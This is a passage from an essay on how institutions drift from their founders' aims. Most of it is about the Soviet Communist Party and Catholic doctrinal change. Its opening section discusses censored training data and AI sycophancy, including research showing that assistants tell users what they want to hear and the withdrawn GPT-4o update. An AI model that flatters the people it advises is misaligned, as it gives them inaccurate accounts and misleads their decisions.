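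Censorship can also affect what AI systems say about politics. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) found that language software trained on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, associated democracy with more negative words than software trained on Chinese-language Wikipedia did. *Propaganda Is Already Influencing Large Language Models* (Waight et al., 2025) found Chinese state media in widely used training data, and showed that further training on such text made a model more favourable to the Chinese government. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) found that Chinese models refused political questions far more often than American models did, even in English, which suggests that censored training text isn't the only cause. A ruler who consulted such a model about his own doctrine might mistake his propaganda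 for independent support.

An AI adviser trained on uncensored data might still be dishonest. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that AI assistants often told users what they wanted to hear, and that human raters sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering, and said that the company had relied too heavily on short-term user feedback. A ruler who rewarded an AI adviser for answers he liked would train it to flatter him, much as Mao trained his officials.

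He could try to avoid this by keeping a private, uncensored model and judging it on predictions he can check, such as next month's grain deliveries. That might work well for harvests, but less well for a doctrine whose results take decades to appear or for opinions that people never express. Today a dictatorship can partly fill such gaps with text from freer countries, and Yang found that such text made censorship systems more accurate. A central authority that censored the whole world would have no freer countries to take text from.

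## How did the Soviet Communist Party's aims change?

The Soviet Communist Party is a useful case for studying internal drift because it wrote down its aims soon after taking power and then governed for about seventy years without a legal rival. Its pay rules, appointment lists and membership figures show roughly when and how far it moved from those aims.

### What the party promised

In *The State and Revolution*, written in 1917, Lenin argued that people should elect all officials, be able to dismiss them at any time, and pay them no more than a worker earns. His party included some of these ideas in its March 1919 programme, which the Communist Party of the Soviet Union (1932) later published in English. Local government would have no officials sent from above. Every member of a soviet, or elected council, would have to do administrative work and rotate through its different branches.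 Eventually the whole working population would take part, and the state would disappear.

The Bolsheviks defended taking political rights away from "exploiters", although they called this temporary, so they weren't promising liberal democracy. They also admitted in the programme that bureaucracy had already partly revived. They blamed the workers' inexperience, the hurried hiring of specialists from the old regime and the loss of educated workers to the army. The founders had therefore noticed the danger within a year and a half of taking power, and they intended rotation to fix it.

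### Pay, shops and flats

Late in 1917 the new government limited its ministers to 500 roubles a month, plus an allowance for children. A later rule, the "party maximum", capped party members' earnings. According to World Socialist Movement's *The Soviet opposition*, this cap mostly held until the end of the 1920s. Then prices rose much faster than wages, and high officials got special shops and dining rooms where prices stayed fixed. They later got their own hospitals, free rest homes and country houses. In 1931 many of the most senior officials began moving into a new block of about 500 flats across the river from the Kremlin, which had its own cinema and shops.

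On 8 February 1932 the Politburo, the party's top committee, abolished the maximum pay for specialists and set much higher limits for managers. The decree, available in a rough translation as *On the rates for communist business executives* (2020), let directors of the largest plants in heavy industry earn up to 700 roubles a month. The limit was 600 in light industry and 500 in most other branches, while "outstanding organizers" of the biggest projects could get 900. The average Soviet wage was then about 120 roubles. The Politburo also ordered officials to redesign taxes and rents so that they wouldn't reduce the increase.

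The change had a respectable justification. Under the old rule, a communist engineer could earn less than the non-party engineer at the next desk, and the decree put them on the same scale. Stalin had argued publicly in 1931 that equal pay drove skilled workers to leave their jobs. The pay change alone might count as reasoned revision. The closed shops and hospitals are harder to justify that way, because they did nothing to reward skill at work and officials preferred not to discuss them in public.

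### How the party filled its posts

The party gave up its aim of having elected officials before it gave up equal pay. In the early 1920s, it set up the nomenklatura, a system of lists of posts that nobody could fill without party approval. *Elites in Soviet and post-Soviet societies* attributes this to the Bolsheviks' urgent need to put politically reliable people in charge everywhere. The word later also came to mean the people who held these posts.

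Each party committee had a list of the posts it controlled. When one became vacant, the committee's staff proposed a candidate and its secretaries approved the choice. The body formally entitled to fill the post then voted for that person. For example, a provincial committee elected its party secretary only from candidates whom the Secretariat of the Central Committee in Moscow had already selected, according to *Why Russia's Democracy Never Began* (Snegovaya, 2023).

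The sociologist Olga Kryshtanovskaya (2005), in *Анатомия российской элиты* (Anatomy of the Russian Elite), takes the size of the lists from a former Central Committee secretary who had supervised appointments in the 1980s. The Politburo's list contained between 800 and 1,800 people at different times. The Secretariat's covered 14,000 to 16,000 posts, and the Central Committee's departments kept track of another 250,000 people. With the lists of lower committees, the total was about 400,000, or between one and two of every thousand Soviet citizens.

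The Secretariat chose the provincial secretaries, who largely decided which delegates went to the party congress. The delegates elected the Central Committee, which elected the Secretariat. Whoever ran the Secretariat could therefore choose the people who elected him, and Stalin ran it from April 1922.

According to Snegovaya, the system rewarded readiness to follow orders more than qualifications. The privileges strengthened this incentive because they came with the post. An official who lost his job could also lose his flat, his doctor and his access to decent food. This certainly gave officials a reason to repeat the party's ideology, and Snegovaya thinks it also gave them a strong reason to absorb it.

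The party also needed competent people, for example to run steelworks. But the economist Lazarev (2001), in *Evolution and transformation of the Soviet elite*, argues that over time a party career came to appeal most to people with poor prospects elsewhere and to those who were good at seeming to work harder than they did. This problem would get worse as the economy grew and able people could do well in science or trade. The argument is theoretical, and Lazarev doesn't measure officials' ability.

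### Purges and promotions

The founders were soon a tiny minority in their own party, which grew from about 24,000 members at the start of 1917 to more than 3.5 million at the start of 1933. Even if all the original members had survived and stayed, they would have made up less than 1 per cent of the party by then. In March 1922 Lenin wrote to a colleague that the party's policy now depended on the prestige of a small group of veterans rather than on its membership, and he warned that even a slight conflict among them could destroy their ability to decide policy. He died less than two years later, and the veterans fought over the succession.

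Lazarev models what the newcomers wanted. An activist does extra work for the party in the hope of promotion, which would bring him a higher income until he retires. Suppose a career lasts forty years and the better post is worth an extra 100 roubles a month. If promotion comes after ten years, he will have the extra money for thirty, so while he waits he will put up with service that costs him up to 300 roubles a month. If he has to wait twenty years, he will accept a cost of only 100, and if thirty, only 33. The party therefore gets much more work out of its activists when promotion is quick.

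Officials as a group benefit from quick promotion, but each would rather keep his own post than make room. The party could create more posts, as it did during rapid industrialisation, or remove some of the people waiting for promotion. Lazarev interprets the purge that began in 1933 as a case of the latter, because party membership had more than doubled in the previous three years. The purge expelled 46 per cent of members who farmed for themselves, 29 per cent of collective farmers and 17.5 per cent of industrial workers, but only 10 per cent of the party's own staff. The most common accusation was "passivity", made against about a quarter of those expelled. Ordinary members were supposed to sit on the purge commissions, but district and regional leaders held most of the seats.

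The third way is for a dictator to force the senior officials out. Stalin's police arrested and shot 98 of the 139 full and candidate members elected to the party's Central Committee in 1934, according to the figures Nikita Khrushchev gave in 1956. Stalin told the 1939 congress that the party had promoted more than 500,000 young members to leading posts in the previous five years. Alexei Kosygin was running a textile mill in 1937 and became minister for the whole industry in January 1939, at 34. Leonid Brezhnev became a regional secretary that year at 32.

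The Great Terror of 1937–38 opened up posts for activists who had earned them, and Lazarev suggests that this was its main purpose. That is doubtful, because most of the roughly 680,000 people shot in those two years were peasants, members of national minorities and others who held no post worth taking. Stalin's fear of disloyalty in a coming war explains more of the killing. But the motive may matter less for the party's values than the result. Most of the people who had made the revolution were gone, replaced by men who had risen under Stalin's secretaries.

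### Brezhnev's "stability of cadres"

The officials who survived Stalin's purges wanted never to go through another. Khrushchev annoyed them in 1961 with a rule that at least a quarter of the Central Committee and its top committee had to be new at each regular election. His colleagues removed him in 1964, and the party dropped the rule in 1966. Brezhnev promised "stability of cadres", meaning that officials could expect to keep their jobs. About half of the Central Committee's full members kept their seats at the 1961 congress, but at least three quarters did at each of the next four.

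The five full members of the Politburo in March 1919 averaged about 39 years old. The average was about 58 in 1966 and almost 70 in 1981, so over those fifteen years the Politburo aged nearly as fast as a fixed group of men would have. Eight of the fourteen full members in 1981 had already been full or candidate members in 1966. The typical age in the Central Committee rose from about 53 in 1961 to 62 in 1981. The men whom Stalin had promoted in their thirties had kept younger officials from rising.

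The party's membership had changed as well. The party used to classify members by social origin, so a manual worker who became an official still counted as a worker. By that method, McAllister and White report, 45.3 per cent of members were workers in 1987. When the party published figures by current occupation in 1990, workers made up 27.6 per cent, and white-collar staff were the largest group at 40.5 per cent.

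Some of the founding aims survived. Industry stayed state-owned until the late 1980s, and the party kept full employment, cheap bread and free schooling. The gap between high and low wages narrowed after Stalin's death. The party first abandoned the promises that constrained officials, such as elections, rotation in office and limits on pay. State ownership suited officials better because they managed state property.

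### Three explanations of the change

Leon Trotsky, who had led the Red Army before Stalin forced him into exile, blamed poverty for the bureaucracy's power. In *The Revolution Betrayed* (1937) he compared the Soviet state to a shop with too few goods. Customers queue, a long queue needs a policeman to keep order, and the policeman makes sure he gets his own share. The revolution had happened in a poor country, war had exhausted the workers, and no richer country had followed Russia's example. But Trotsky refused to call the bureaucracy a new ruling class, because its members couldn't sell the factories they ran or leave them to their children. He predicted that they would eventually want to, and would turn their posts into property unless the workers overthrew them.

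Milovan Djilas had been vice-president of communist Yugoslavia, and was in prison when *The New Class* came out in 1957. He argued that officials already owned the economy collectively, since they alone decided how to use it and took proceeds from it for themselves. He blamed the party's monopoly of power, so he thought it made little difference how poor the country was or which communists were in charge.

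Michael Voslensky, a Soviet historian who settled in West Germany, focused on the appointment lists in *Nomenklatura*, first published in German in 1980. He described how Lenin's professional revolutionaries recruited careerists to help them govern, and how the careerists, with Stalin as their patron, displaced the revolutionaries and then chose successors like themselves. The Soviet authorities classified the book as top secret, and according to Kryshtanovskaya, the Central Committee library held the only copy.

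Each account gives a different cause for the change, so the evidence can help to choose between them. Trotsky's explanation fits the early 1930s, when closed shops multiplied as food ran short. But the closed shops were still open in 1980, when Soviet citizens were several times richer. A defender of Trotsky could answer that shortages had continued because the state kept prices too low. Trotsky also had an interest in dating the betrayal to after his own fall, although he had supported the 1921 ban on factions, which made it harder for anyone to oppose Stalin's appointments. Djilas's account is supported by the similar privileges that appeared under very different leaders in Yugoslavia, China and eastern Europe, but it explains little about why the changes came when they did. Voslensky's account matches the third premise of the argument for internal drift most closely, and it fits the dates,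 since the lists came before the higher pay. But nobody tested what the careerists believed when they joined, so some may have been sincere recruits who changed in office.

### How officials seized the assets

Trotsky's prediction about property came true about fifty years later. In *Stealing the State* (1998), the political scientist Steven Solnick compares the last years of Soviet rule to a run on a bank. Depositors leave their money in a bank they trust, but once they suspect it will fail, each tries to withdraw before the others, and the rush makes it fail. Soviet officials controlled state-owned buildings, equipment and accounts, and they left them alone as long as they expected their superiors to punish theft.

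Suppose an official's post is worth 10 to him if the hierarchy survives and nothing if it collapses. The assets in his care are worth 6 to him if he steals them without being caught. In normal times the hierarchy has a 95 per cent chance of surviving and a 90 per cent chance of catching him, so loyalty is worth 9.5 and theft only 0.6. If the chance of survival drops to 40 per cent and the chance of being caught to 20 per cent, loyalty is worth 4 and theft 4.8. Each official who then steals makes collapse more likely and gives the inspectors more cases to handle, so the next official has more reason to steal too.

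Solnick studied military conscription, the system that assigned graduates to jobs, and the Komsomol (the party's youth league), which is the clearest case. *Бизнес-элита и олигархи* (The Business Elite and Oligarchs, Kryshtanovskaya 2002) traces the origins of the Russian business class to youth science centres, which the party allowed to sign contracts with enterprises and pay workers in cash. State enterprises had plenty of bank credit that they couldn't legally turn into wages, but the centres could turn it into banknotes and keep a cut. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, later Russia's richest man, began at one of these centres. By the time the Komsomol dissolved itself in September 1991, much of its wealth was in businesses that its officials ran.

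In this account, officials could start stealing without any change in their values. An official who had cared only about his career since 1970 would have obeyed his superiors under Brezhnev and gone into business under Gorbachev. Promotion may have filled the party with such people decades earlier, with little visible effect because their superiors could still punish theft.

### Who ran Russia afterwards

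In *From Soviet Nomenklatura to Russian Élite* (1996), Olga Kryshtanovskaya and Stephen White found that 75 per cent of President Boris Yeltsin's leading circle, 74 per cent of his government, 82 per cent of regional leaders and 61 per cent of the business elite had come from the Soviet nomenklatura. Kryshtanovskaya later compared groups from five dates between 1981 and 2002. The 2002 group included 24 members of the Security Council, 58 of the government and 178 regional leaders. By her figures, which Snegovaya cites, former members of the nomenklatura made up 78 per cent of the regional elite in 1992 and still 66 per cent in 2002.

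In *Long Soviet shadows*, Snegovaya and Petrov (2022) asked the same question about Vladimir Putin's Russia, looking at the top 100 people in 2010 and in 2020. They drew up the list using both official position and experts' ratings of influence, according to The Insider's *They are from the Soviet Union*. About 60 per cent had begun a nomenklatura career before 1991 or had parents in the nomenklatura, although the nomenklatura and their families had been only 1 to 3 per cent of the Soviet population. Security and military men, who get more attention, made up 30 to 37 per cent.

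These percentages can mislead because the lists covered nearly every responsible job in the country. In 1992 almost anyone who had ever managed a factory or a city had been on one, so a high figure for the early 1990s partly reflects a shortage of other experienced people. But that shortage doesn't fully explain the Russian figure, because Poland's communists had controlled appointments too, and Snegovaya cites an estimate that former party members made up 30 per cent of Poland's political elite in 1993, compared with 80 to 90 per cent of Russia's.

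The Soviet officials who survived into the new elite were the deputies, who had waited behind the old men of Brezhnev's leadership and moved up when they fell. Rigby, in *New Top Elites for Old in Russian Politics* (1999), compared the 135 people at the very top in 1988 with the 98 at the top in 1996, and found that hardly anyone had passed directly from one group to the other. Snegovaya and Petrov likewise found that most of the ties in Putin's elite were to the middle and lower ranks of the Soviet hierarchy. The Moscow Times' *The truth about Russian elite nepotism isn't so simple* (2026) objects to calling this elite a hereditary aristocracy, since many of its members are the children of minor officials.

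The political scientist David Lane (1997), in *Transition under Eltsin*, makes a more basic criticism, that nomenklatura origin is a poor indicator of change in an elite and that the elite's values and outlook are crucial. This seems right, and it limits what the figures can show about drift. Many of the same people ran a communist state in 1985 and a capitalist one in 1995, so a count of origins would have shown continuity while the official doctrine was reversed. Snegovaya argues that they kept other values, especially loyalty to superiors and suspicion of open competition for office. The Nemtsov Foundation (2025) similarly argues that Putin's way of recruiting officials increasingly resembles the nomenklatura and may matter more than the family ties. If so, the party's method of selecting officials has continued after the doctrine it was supposed to protect was abandoned.

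### Believers, oil and the West

Mikhail Gorbachev, who started the final crisis, seems to have believed in socialism, which complicates the account of careerists taking over the party and then selling it. Stephen Kotkin argues in *Armageddon Averted* (2001) that Gorbachev and his allies wanted to recover the humane socialism that they thought Stalin had ruined. In 1988 Gorbachev broke up the party's central apparatus, which he saw as an obstacle to reform. But the apparatus also held the state together, and the officials below no longer had anyone to fear. Vladislav Zubok's *Collapse* (2021) similarly portrays a leader who kept returning to Lenin for guidance. Zubok gives much of the blame to reforms of 1987 and 1988, which let enterprises keep more of their money and made it possible for new businesses to drain it. On this evidence Solnick's bank run did happen, but it was made possible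 by a leader who seems to have wanted to save socialism.

Preference falsification probably helps explain why a system that had rewarded conformity for sixty years chose Gorbachev. Older colleagues promoted an energetic and apparently orthodox provincial secretary because they could judge his conduct but not his private doubts. Once he was general secretary, many officials disliked his reforms, but they were used to obeying orders from above, which helped him. They didn't try to remove him by force until August 1991, and by then he had given up the party's legal monopoly of power.

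Economic trouble mattered too. Growth had been slowing for years, and in 1986 the price of oil, the country's main export, fell by about half. Kotkin points out that the Soviet Union also compared less well with the capitalist world than it had in the 1930s, when capitalist countries had mass unemployment and Soviet industry was growing fast. By the 1970s western workers had cars and full shops, and Soviet officials who travelled could see them. Alexander Yakovlev, for example, perhaps the boldest of Gorbachev's advisers, had spent ten years as ambassador to Canada.

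### What if the party had had no rivals?

The Soviet Union can't show by itself what happens to an authority with no rivals, because rival states influenced both its turn to dictatorship and its later reforms. Lazarev lists growing expectations of war among the causes of that turn, and of forced industrialisation, in 1928. The need for tanks and steel was also one reason to pay factory directors well. Later, the same rivals made Soviet failure visible and gave reformers something to copy.

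The timing of the changes helps a little to separate these effects. The party created its appointment lists soon after winning the civil war, when no great power was about to attack it. It was probably safest in the 1970s, after matching the United States in nuclear weapons, and its leadership changed least in that period. Control from above, restricted entry to office and aging leaders would probably have developed without foreign enemies. It is less certain that the terror and the collapse would have happened without them. If no outsider could have embarrassed it, an authority like Brezhnev's might have lasted much longer.

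Officials of a single world authority might also have less to gain by stealing. In 1990, Soviet officials could move money to foreign banks, and western company law gave them a ready-made way to become owners. Under a single world authority, stolen property would be safe only if the thieves could first change the law, so they would have a stronger reason to capture the authority than to let it fall.

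The party began to replace elected officials with appointed ones within about six years of the revolution. It lifted the cap on pay after fifteen years, and most of the leading revolutionaries were dead after twenty-one. The leader had changed only once by then, from Lenin to Stalin, but the membership below had turned over and multiplied many times, so counting changes of leader would badly underestimate the rate of drift. The party kept state ownership for about seventy years, though, so no single rate describes how quickly it lost its founders' values.

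## Has the Catholic Church managed to change its teaching slowly and on purpose?

The Soviet party abandoned several of its founders' promises within two decades. The Catholic Church is far older, and its theologians have an explicit theory of how its teaching may change. They hold that God's public revelation ended with the apostles, so later generations may explain it more fully but may not contradict it. If the Church's teaching has changed in this way, the change is deliberate revision rather than internal drift.

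The Church isn't a central authority today, because it can't stop anyone from joining another religion. It came closer in medieval western Europe, where kings and city governments punished heretics on its behalf. Among Catholics, the pope still has the final word on doctrine.

### Who can change a doctrine

The most solemn way to settle a doctrine is an ecumenical council, a meeting of bishops from the whole Church. Catholics count 21, from Nicaea in 325 to the Second Vatican Council of 1962–65. The bishops debate and amend drafts, and the pope must approve the result. Councils slow change mainly because they are rare. After the Council of Trent closed in 1563, the next one didn't open until 1869.

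A pope can also act alone, for example by issuing an encyclical (a letter to the whole Church) or amending the Catechism, the official summary of Catholic teaching. In 1870 the First Vatican Council declared that a pope can't err when he formally defines a doctrine for all Catholics. The only clear use of this power since then was in 1950, when Pius XII defined the doctrine that Mary was taken bodily into heaven.

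Rome treats revealed and "definitive" doctrines as irreversible, but most teaching has a lower grade of authority. A later pope can revise this ordinary teaching, to which Catholics owe respect and obedience but not faith. Rome claims even less authority for some texts. The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith's *Venite ad me* (2026), about how parents and parishes pass on their religion, is a set of "considerations" that leaves the subject open. The grades protect the core of the faith from a hasty pope, but they also make it easy for the Church's defenders to say that whatever has changed was never part of the core. Rome has never published a complete list of which doctrines belong to which grade.

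The Dicastery is the Vatican's doctrinal office, which Paul III founded in 1542 as the Roman Inquisition. It advises the pope and examines theologians' work, so it can delay a new idea for years. In the mid-1950s the American Jesuit John Courtney Murray stopped publishing on religious freedom under pressure from Rome. A decade later, after an American cardinal had brought him to the Second Vatican Council as an expert, he helped draft its declaration in favour of religious freedom. The office can also resist popular demands. In November 2025 it ruled out calling Mary "Co-redemptrix", a title that campaigners had promoted for about a century.

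Some Catholics think the office itself is changing. Altieri (2026), in *New DDF doc highlights dangers of 'mission creep'*, compares its proper job to that of a baseball umpire calling balls and strikes, and complains that it has started coaching the teams.

### How cardinals choose a pope

Roman nobles and German emperors often decided who became pope until 1059, when Nicholas II gave cardinals the leading role. Since 1179 a candidate has needed two thirds of their votes to win. Popes appoint the cardinals, and only cardinals under 80 may vote.

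Popes appoint the cardinals who elect their successors, much as the Soviet Secretariat picked the people who elected it. Francis had appointed 108 of the 133 cardinals who elected his successor, Leo XIV, in May 2025, well over the 89 needed to win. But a pope's appointees don't reliably choose someone like him. John Paul II had appointed almost all the cardinals who chose his doctrinal chief as Benedict XVI in 2005, but eight years later the appointees of those two popes elected Francis, who later changed the teaching on the death penalty. In 1958 the cardinals chose John XXIII, who was 76, probably expecting a few quiet years, but he called the Second Vatican Council.

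Stalin's appointees voted while he was alive and could see what they did, whereas cardinals vote in secret after the pope who appointed them has died or resigned, so they have no patron to fear. This reduces the pressure to conform, but it also means nobody can be sure beforehand what they privately think.

The two-thirds rule favours candidates whom most factions can accept, since 45 of the 133 electors could have blocked anyone. The rule offers no protection after the election, because the new pope needs nobody's vote to change ordinary teaching. Celibacy removes the problem of heirs by birth, though popes routinely made their nephews cardinals until Innocent XII ended the custom in 1692.

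A new pope can also quietly drop his predecessor's plans. Aleteia's *New Vatican document addresses "epochal change"* (2026) notes that this happens to some projects but didn't happen to *Venite ad me*, which Francis requested and Leo approved.

### Newman's seven notes

The best-known attempt to distinguish legitimate changes from illegitimate ones comes from John Henry Newman, in *An Essay on the Development of Christian Doctrine*. He wrote it in 1845, while he was leaving the Church of England to become a Catholic. Protestants argued that many Catholic doctrines were corruptions because the first Christians hadn't taught them. Newman replied that a living idea grows, and he proposed seven signs, or "notes", of healthy growth. Newman Reader's *Chapter 5. Genuine Developments Contrasted with Corruptions* reproduces them in full:

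1. Preservation of type: the idea keeps its essential character, as a person does between infancy and adulthood.
2. Continuity of principles: doctrines may expand, but the principles beneath them stay the same.
3. Power of assimilation: the idea absorbs material from outside without losing its identity.
4. Logical sequence: later doctrines follow from earlier ones, even if nobody reasoned them out at the time.
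5. Anticipation of its future: hints of the later doctrine appear early.
6. Conservative action upon its past: the new doctrine protects earlier ones and doesn't reverse them.
7. Chronic vigour: the idea stays active for a long time, whereas corruption is brief.

Newman took many of his examples from politics, so the notes can apply to any institution. When Augustus turned the Roman Republic into an empire, he kept the old offices and held several of them himself. Newman counted this as a real corruption behind a small change in appearance. He said the same of Rome's tribunes, who won privileges to protect ordinary people and later wanted those privileges for themselves. Something similar happened to Michels's party officials. Newman also thought refusing all change could be a corruption, because a group might keep the letter of a teaching and miss its point.

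According to CBCEW's *Development of Doctrine*, a page by the Catholic bishops of England and Wales, he first called the seven signs "tests" but later chose the more cautious word "notes". None of them is conclusive, so they don't amount to a mechanical procedure. But his approach has great prestige in Rome, and in November 2025 Leo XIV made him a Doctor of the Church, an honour reserved for the most important Catholic teachers.

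### Usury

Medieval theologians used "usury" for any charge for a loan itself, however small. In 1179 the Third Lateran Council barred open usurers from communion and Christian burial. In 1312 the Council of Vienne ruled that anyone who obstinately denied that usury was a sin should be punished as a heretic.

Theologians let a lender recover certain costs. If he had to sell a field cheaply to make the loan, he could claim the loss. Many theologians eventually let him also claim the profit he would have made by investing the money elsewhere. In a commercial city, almost any lender could say he had given up an investment.

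Benedict XIV restated the ban on interest in 1745 in *Vix pervenit*, a letter to the bishops of Italy. He said that interest was sinful even if the rate was low and the borrower was a rich man who would put the money to good use, though he still let lenders claim separately for losses. In 1830 a French bishop asked what confessors should do about people who took interest at the legal rate. Pius VIII answered that they should be left in peace, provided they would accept any future decision by Rome. Rome never issued one, and the 1917 code of Church law allowed legal interest unless it was clearly excessive, while repeating that a loan by itself gives no right to a profit.

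### Slavery

In a bull of 1452, Pope Nicholas V gave the king of Portugal permission to conquer certain non-Christian peoples and "to reduce their persons to perpetual slavery". TheGrio's *Pope Leo XIV apologizes for Catholic Church's role in legitimizing slavery* (2026) says that this bull and another of 1455 became a basis for European claims to land in Africa and the Americas. But in 1537 Paul III declared that indigenous people kept their liberty and property even if they weren't Christian, and in 1839 Gregory XVI condemned the slave trade. Yet in 1866 the Church's doctrinal office, with Pius IX's approval, still told a missionary bishop that slavery in itself was not contrary to natural or divine law.

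Leo XIII condemned slavery in 1888, long after many countries had abolished it, as the Irish Examiner's *Pope makes historic apology for Holy See's own role in legitimising slavery* points out. In 1993 John Paul II included it in a list of acts that are always wrong.

Leo XIV apologised for the popes' part in slavery in his first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, in May 2026 (quoted in Catholic Culture's *Pope Leo asks pardon for Holy See's complicitly in slavery*, 2026). He admits that Rome intervened several times to regulate and legitimise subjugation and sometimes enslavement. He also says that the Church had always affirmed human dignity but took eighteen centuries to recognise explicitly that slavery was incompatible with it.

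### Religious liberty

Medieval and early modern popes expected Catholic rulers to suppress heresy. In 1520 Leo X condemned Martin Luther's claim that burning heretics was against the will of the Holy Spirit. In 1864 Pius IX issued the *Syllabus of Errors*, a list of 80 propositions he rejected. One was that everyone is free to adopt whatever religion reason leads them to think true. Another was that Catholicism should no longer be the only religion of the state.

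In December 1965 the Second Vatican Council declared in *Dignitatis humanae* that every person has a right to religious freedom. It said governments must not force people to act against their beliefs or, within limits, stop them from practising their religion. Of the four changes, this one involved the most deliberation. The bishops worked through several drafts from 1963 onwards, and the council's leaders put off a vote in 1964 to give critics another year. Opposition fell from about 10 per cent in a preliminary vote in September 1965 to 3 per cent in the final vote in December, which was 2,308 to 70.

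### The death penalty

In 1208 Innocent III required a group of former heretics to profess that a state could execute criminals without mortal sin. The Papal States carried out executions until 1870. John Paul II's Catechism of 1992 still accepted the death penalty in cases of extreme gravity, but told governments to prefer bloodless means where those were enough. In the 1997 edition he limited the death penalty to cases where nothing else could protect people's lives, and added that such cases were practically non-existent.

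In 2018, Pope Francis replaced the Catechism's paragraph on the death penalty with one that calls the practice "inadmissible" because it attacks human dignity. No council discussed the new wording. In an accompanying letter, the Vatican's doctrinal office described the change as a development that didn't contradict earlier teaching.

### How long the changes took

The four changes look slow or fast depending on the starting date. For each old teaching, the table gives an early official statement, a late restatement and the first text that clearly departed from it.

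| Subject | Early statement | Late restatement | Departure | Years from early statement | Years from restatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usury | 1312 | 1745 | 1830 | 518 | 85 |
| Slavery | 1452 | 1866 | 1888 | 436 | 22 |
| Religious liberty | 1520 | 1864 | 1965 | 445 | 101 |
| Death penalty | 1208 | 1997 | 2018 | 810 | 21 |

The old teachings lasted four to eight centuries, far longer than any Soviet promise. But each departure came within about a century of a formal restatement, and two came within 22 years. Rome defended slavery in 1866 and condemned it in 1888, with only one change of pope in between. So the Church's teaching has tended to stay the same long after practice or opinion changed and then to change quickly, rather than changing at a slow, steady rate.

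### Development, reversal or corruption

Defenders of continuity argue that in each case the principle stayed the same while the circumstances changed. Medieval loans often went to desperate peasants, while modern ones mostly finance business, so a charge that was exploitative in 1312 might be fair in 1830. Modern prisons can hold killers whom a medieval town could not. On religious liberty, they argue that Pius IX was rejecting the idea that all religions are equally true, whereas the council only limited what governments may do to people. Slavery is harder for them to explain. Catholic Insight's *Slavery, Scripture, and the Church* (2026) maintains that Catholic doctrine never made slavery a moral ideal. That may be true, but the Church still permitted slavery when Nicholas V authorised it.

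John Noonan, an American federal judge and historian, argues in *A Church That Can and Cannot Change* (2005) that the Church has reversed itself. By his account, it came to allow interest, which it had forbidden, and to forbid slavery, which it had allowed. It also went from requiring the persecution of heretics to prohibiting it. Noonan was a Catholic and approved of these changes. He thought Christians had learned from experience and from imagining themselves in other people's places. The theologian Avery Dulles replied that year that Noonan exaggerated the breaks by paying too little attention to the qualifications in the older texts.

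Traditionalists agree with Noonan that the Church reversed itself, and consider this a disaster. Archbishop Marcel Lefebvre argued that *Dignitatis humanae* contradicted what Pius IX and other popes had taught. He founded the Society of St Pius X in 1970, and in 1988 he consecrated four bishops without the pope's permission, for which Rome declared him excommunicated.

Critics who think Catholic teaching was corrupted disagree about when this began. According to Church Life Journal's *John Henry Newman and the Possibility of Doctrinal Corruption*, the historian Edward Gibbon and Newman's brother Francis saw all Catholic dogma as a series of corruptions. The theologians Edward Pusey and Ignaz von Döllinger thought serious corruption began only in the nineteenth century.

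Newman's notes don't settle this dispute, because they can lead to different conclusions about a single case, such as the move from the ruling of 1866 to the condemnation of slavery. The sixth note counts against that change, since Newman says that developments which "contradict and reverse" earlier doctrine are "certainly corrupt". The change looks healthy by the second note if human dignity is the relevant principle. The seventh is awkward for defenders of the change because Newman treats long duration as a sign of health, and Christians had tolerated slavery for eighteen centuries. He allows that decay, unlike corruption, can be slow, and says that some beliefs hold together from habit and then collapse at the first rough contact with the outside world. Toleration of slavery might be one of them, but allowing that exception makes the seventh note compatible with almost any history.

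### Can the Church detect its own drift?

Leo XIV relies mainly on the argument from principles. In *Membri della Commissione Teologica Internazionale* (2026), a speech to theologians on 25 November, he cited war, slavery and the death penalty as subjects on which the Church had developed its principles without breaking with its past teaching. But a sufficiently general principle can survive almost any change. By Leo's own account, the Church affirmed the dignity of every human being throughout the centuries when popes authorised slavery. The principle was too weak to prevent that error, so its survival is poor evidence that nothing went wrong.

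The theologians in Leo's audience advise the doctrinal office. There can be at most 30 of them, and they serve five-year terms that the pope may renew (Catholic World Report, *Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). Like the judges in Bostrom's safety pact, they owe their places to someone whose decisions they may have to assess. They could still be honest and learned, but an outsider would have trouble learning much from their approval. For example, if such a panel approved 95 per cent of genuine developments and 90 per cent of corruptions, someone who began with even odds that a change was genuine would be only about 51 per cent sure after learning of its approval.

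In 681 the Third Council of Constantinople condemned Pope Honorius I, who had died more than forty years earlier, for supporting a heresy about the will of Christ. Leo's apology is also a serious admission, though Bishop Edward Braxton calls it "long overdue" in *Paragraph 176 of 'Magnifica Humanitas' and Pope Leo XIV's apology* (2026). Both cases show that the Church can recognise error in dead popes, but it is much less willing to say that a current doctrine replaced a false one.

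Popes also seldom repeal old texts, which makes change harder to detect. In 2023 the Vatican repudiated the Doctrine of Discovery, the theory behind European claims to land overseas, but TheGrio notes that it has never formally rescinded the fifteenth-century bulls. Observers then have to interpret what popes leave out. Angelus News' *Pope Leo pushes for clear guidance on Catholic doctrine on faith* (2026) notes that when Leo listed the doctrinal office's main documents in January 2026, he omitted *Fiducia supplicans*, the disputed declaration of December 2023 that allowed blessings for same-sex couples. The omission need not have been a signal, because ZENIT's *Leo XIV to the Congregation for the Dicastery of the Faith* (2026), a translation of the speech, shows that he was listing documents from "the last two years", and the declaration was a few weeks too old.

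A fairer test would be to apply the criteria before a change happens. If someone in 1866 had asked the doctrinal office which future statement would contradict its ruling, "slavery is always wrong" would have been an obvious answer. The Church could try this now with war. Since Augustine in the fifth century, Catholics have discussed when a war can be just, and the National Catholic Reporter says that Leo calls just war theory "outdated" in *Magnifica humanitas*. Theologians could write down today which changes would develop the old teaching and which would abandon it. Their successors could still ignore the answer, but they would have to do so openly.

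### Benedictine abbeys

The Church also contains many small self-governing institutions, which allow something closer to a statistical test. Rost, Inauen and colleagues (2010), in *The corporate governance of Benedictine abbeys*, examined how long abbeys in Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and German-speaking Switzerland lasted and why they closed. Their 2008 working paper reports that the abbeys lasted almost 500 years on average and that only a quarter broke up because of agency problems, such as abbots and monks enriching themselves, which is about one such closure for every 2,000 years of abbey life.

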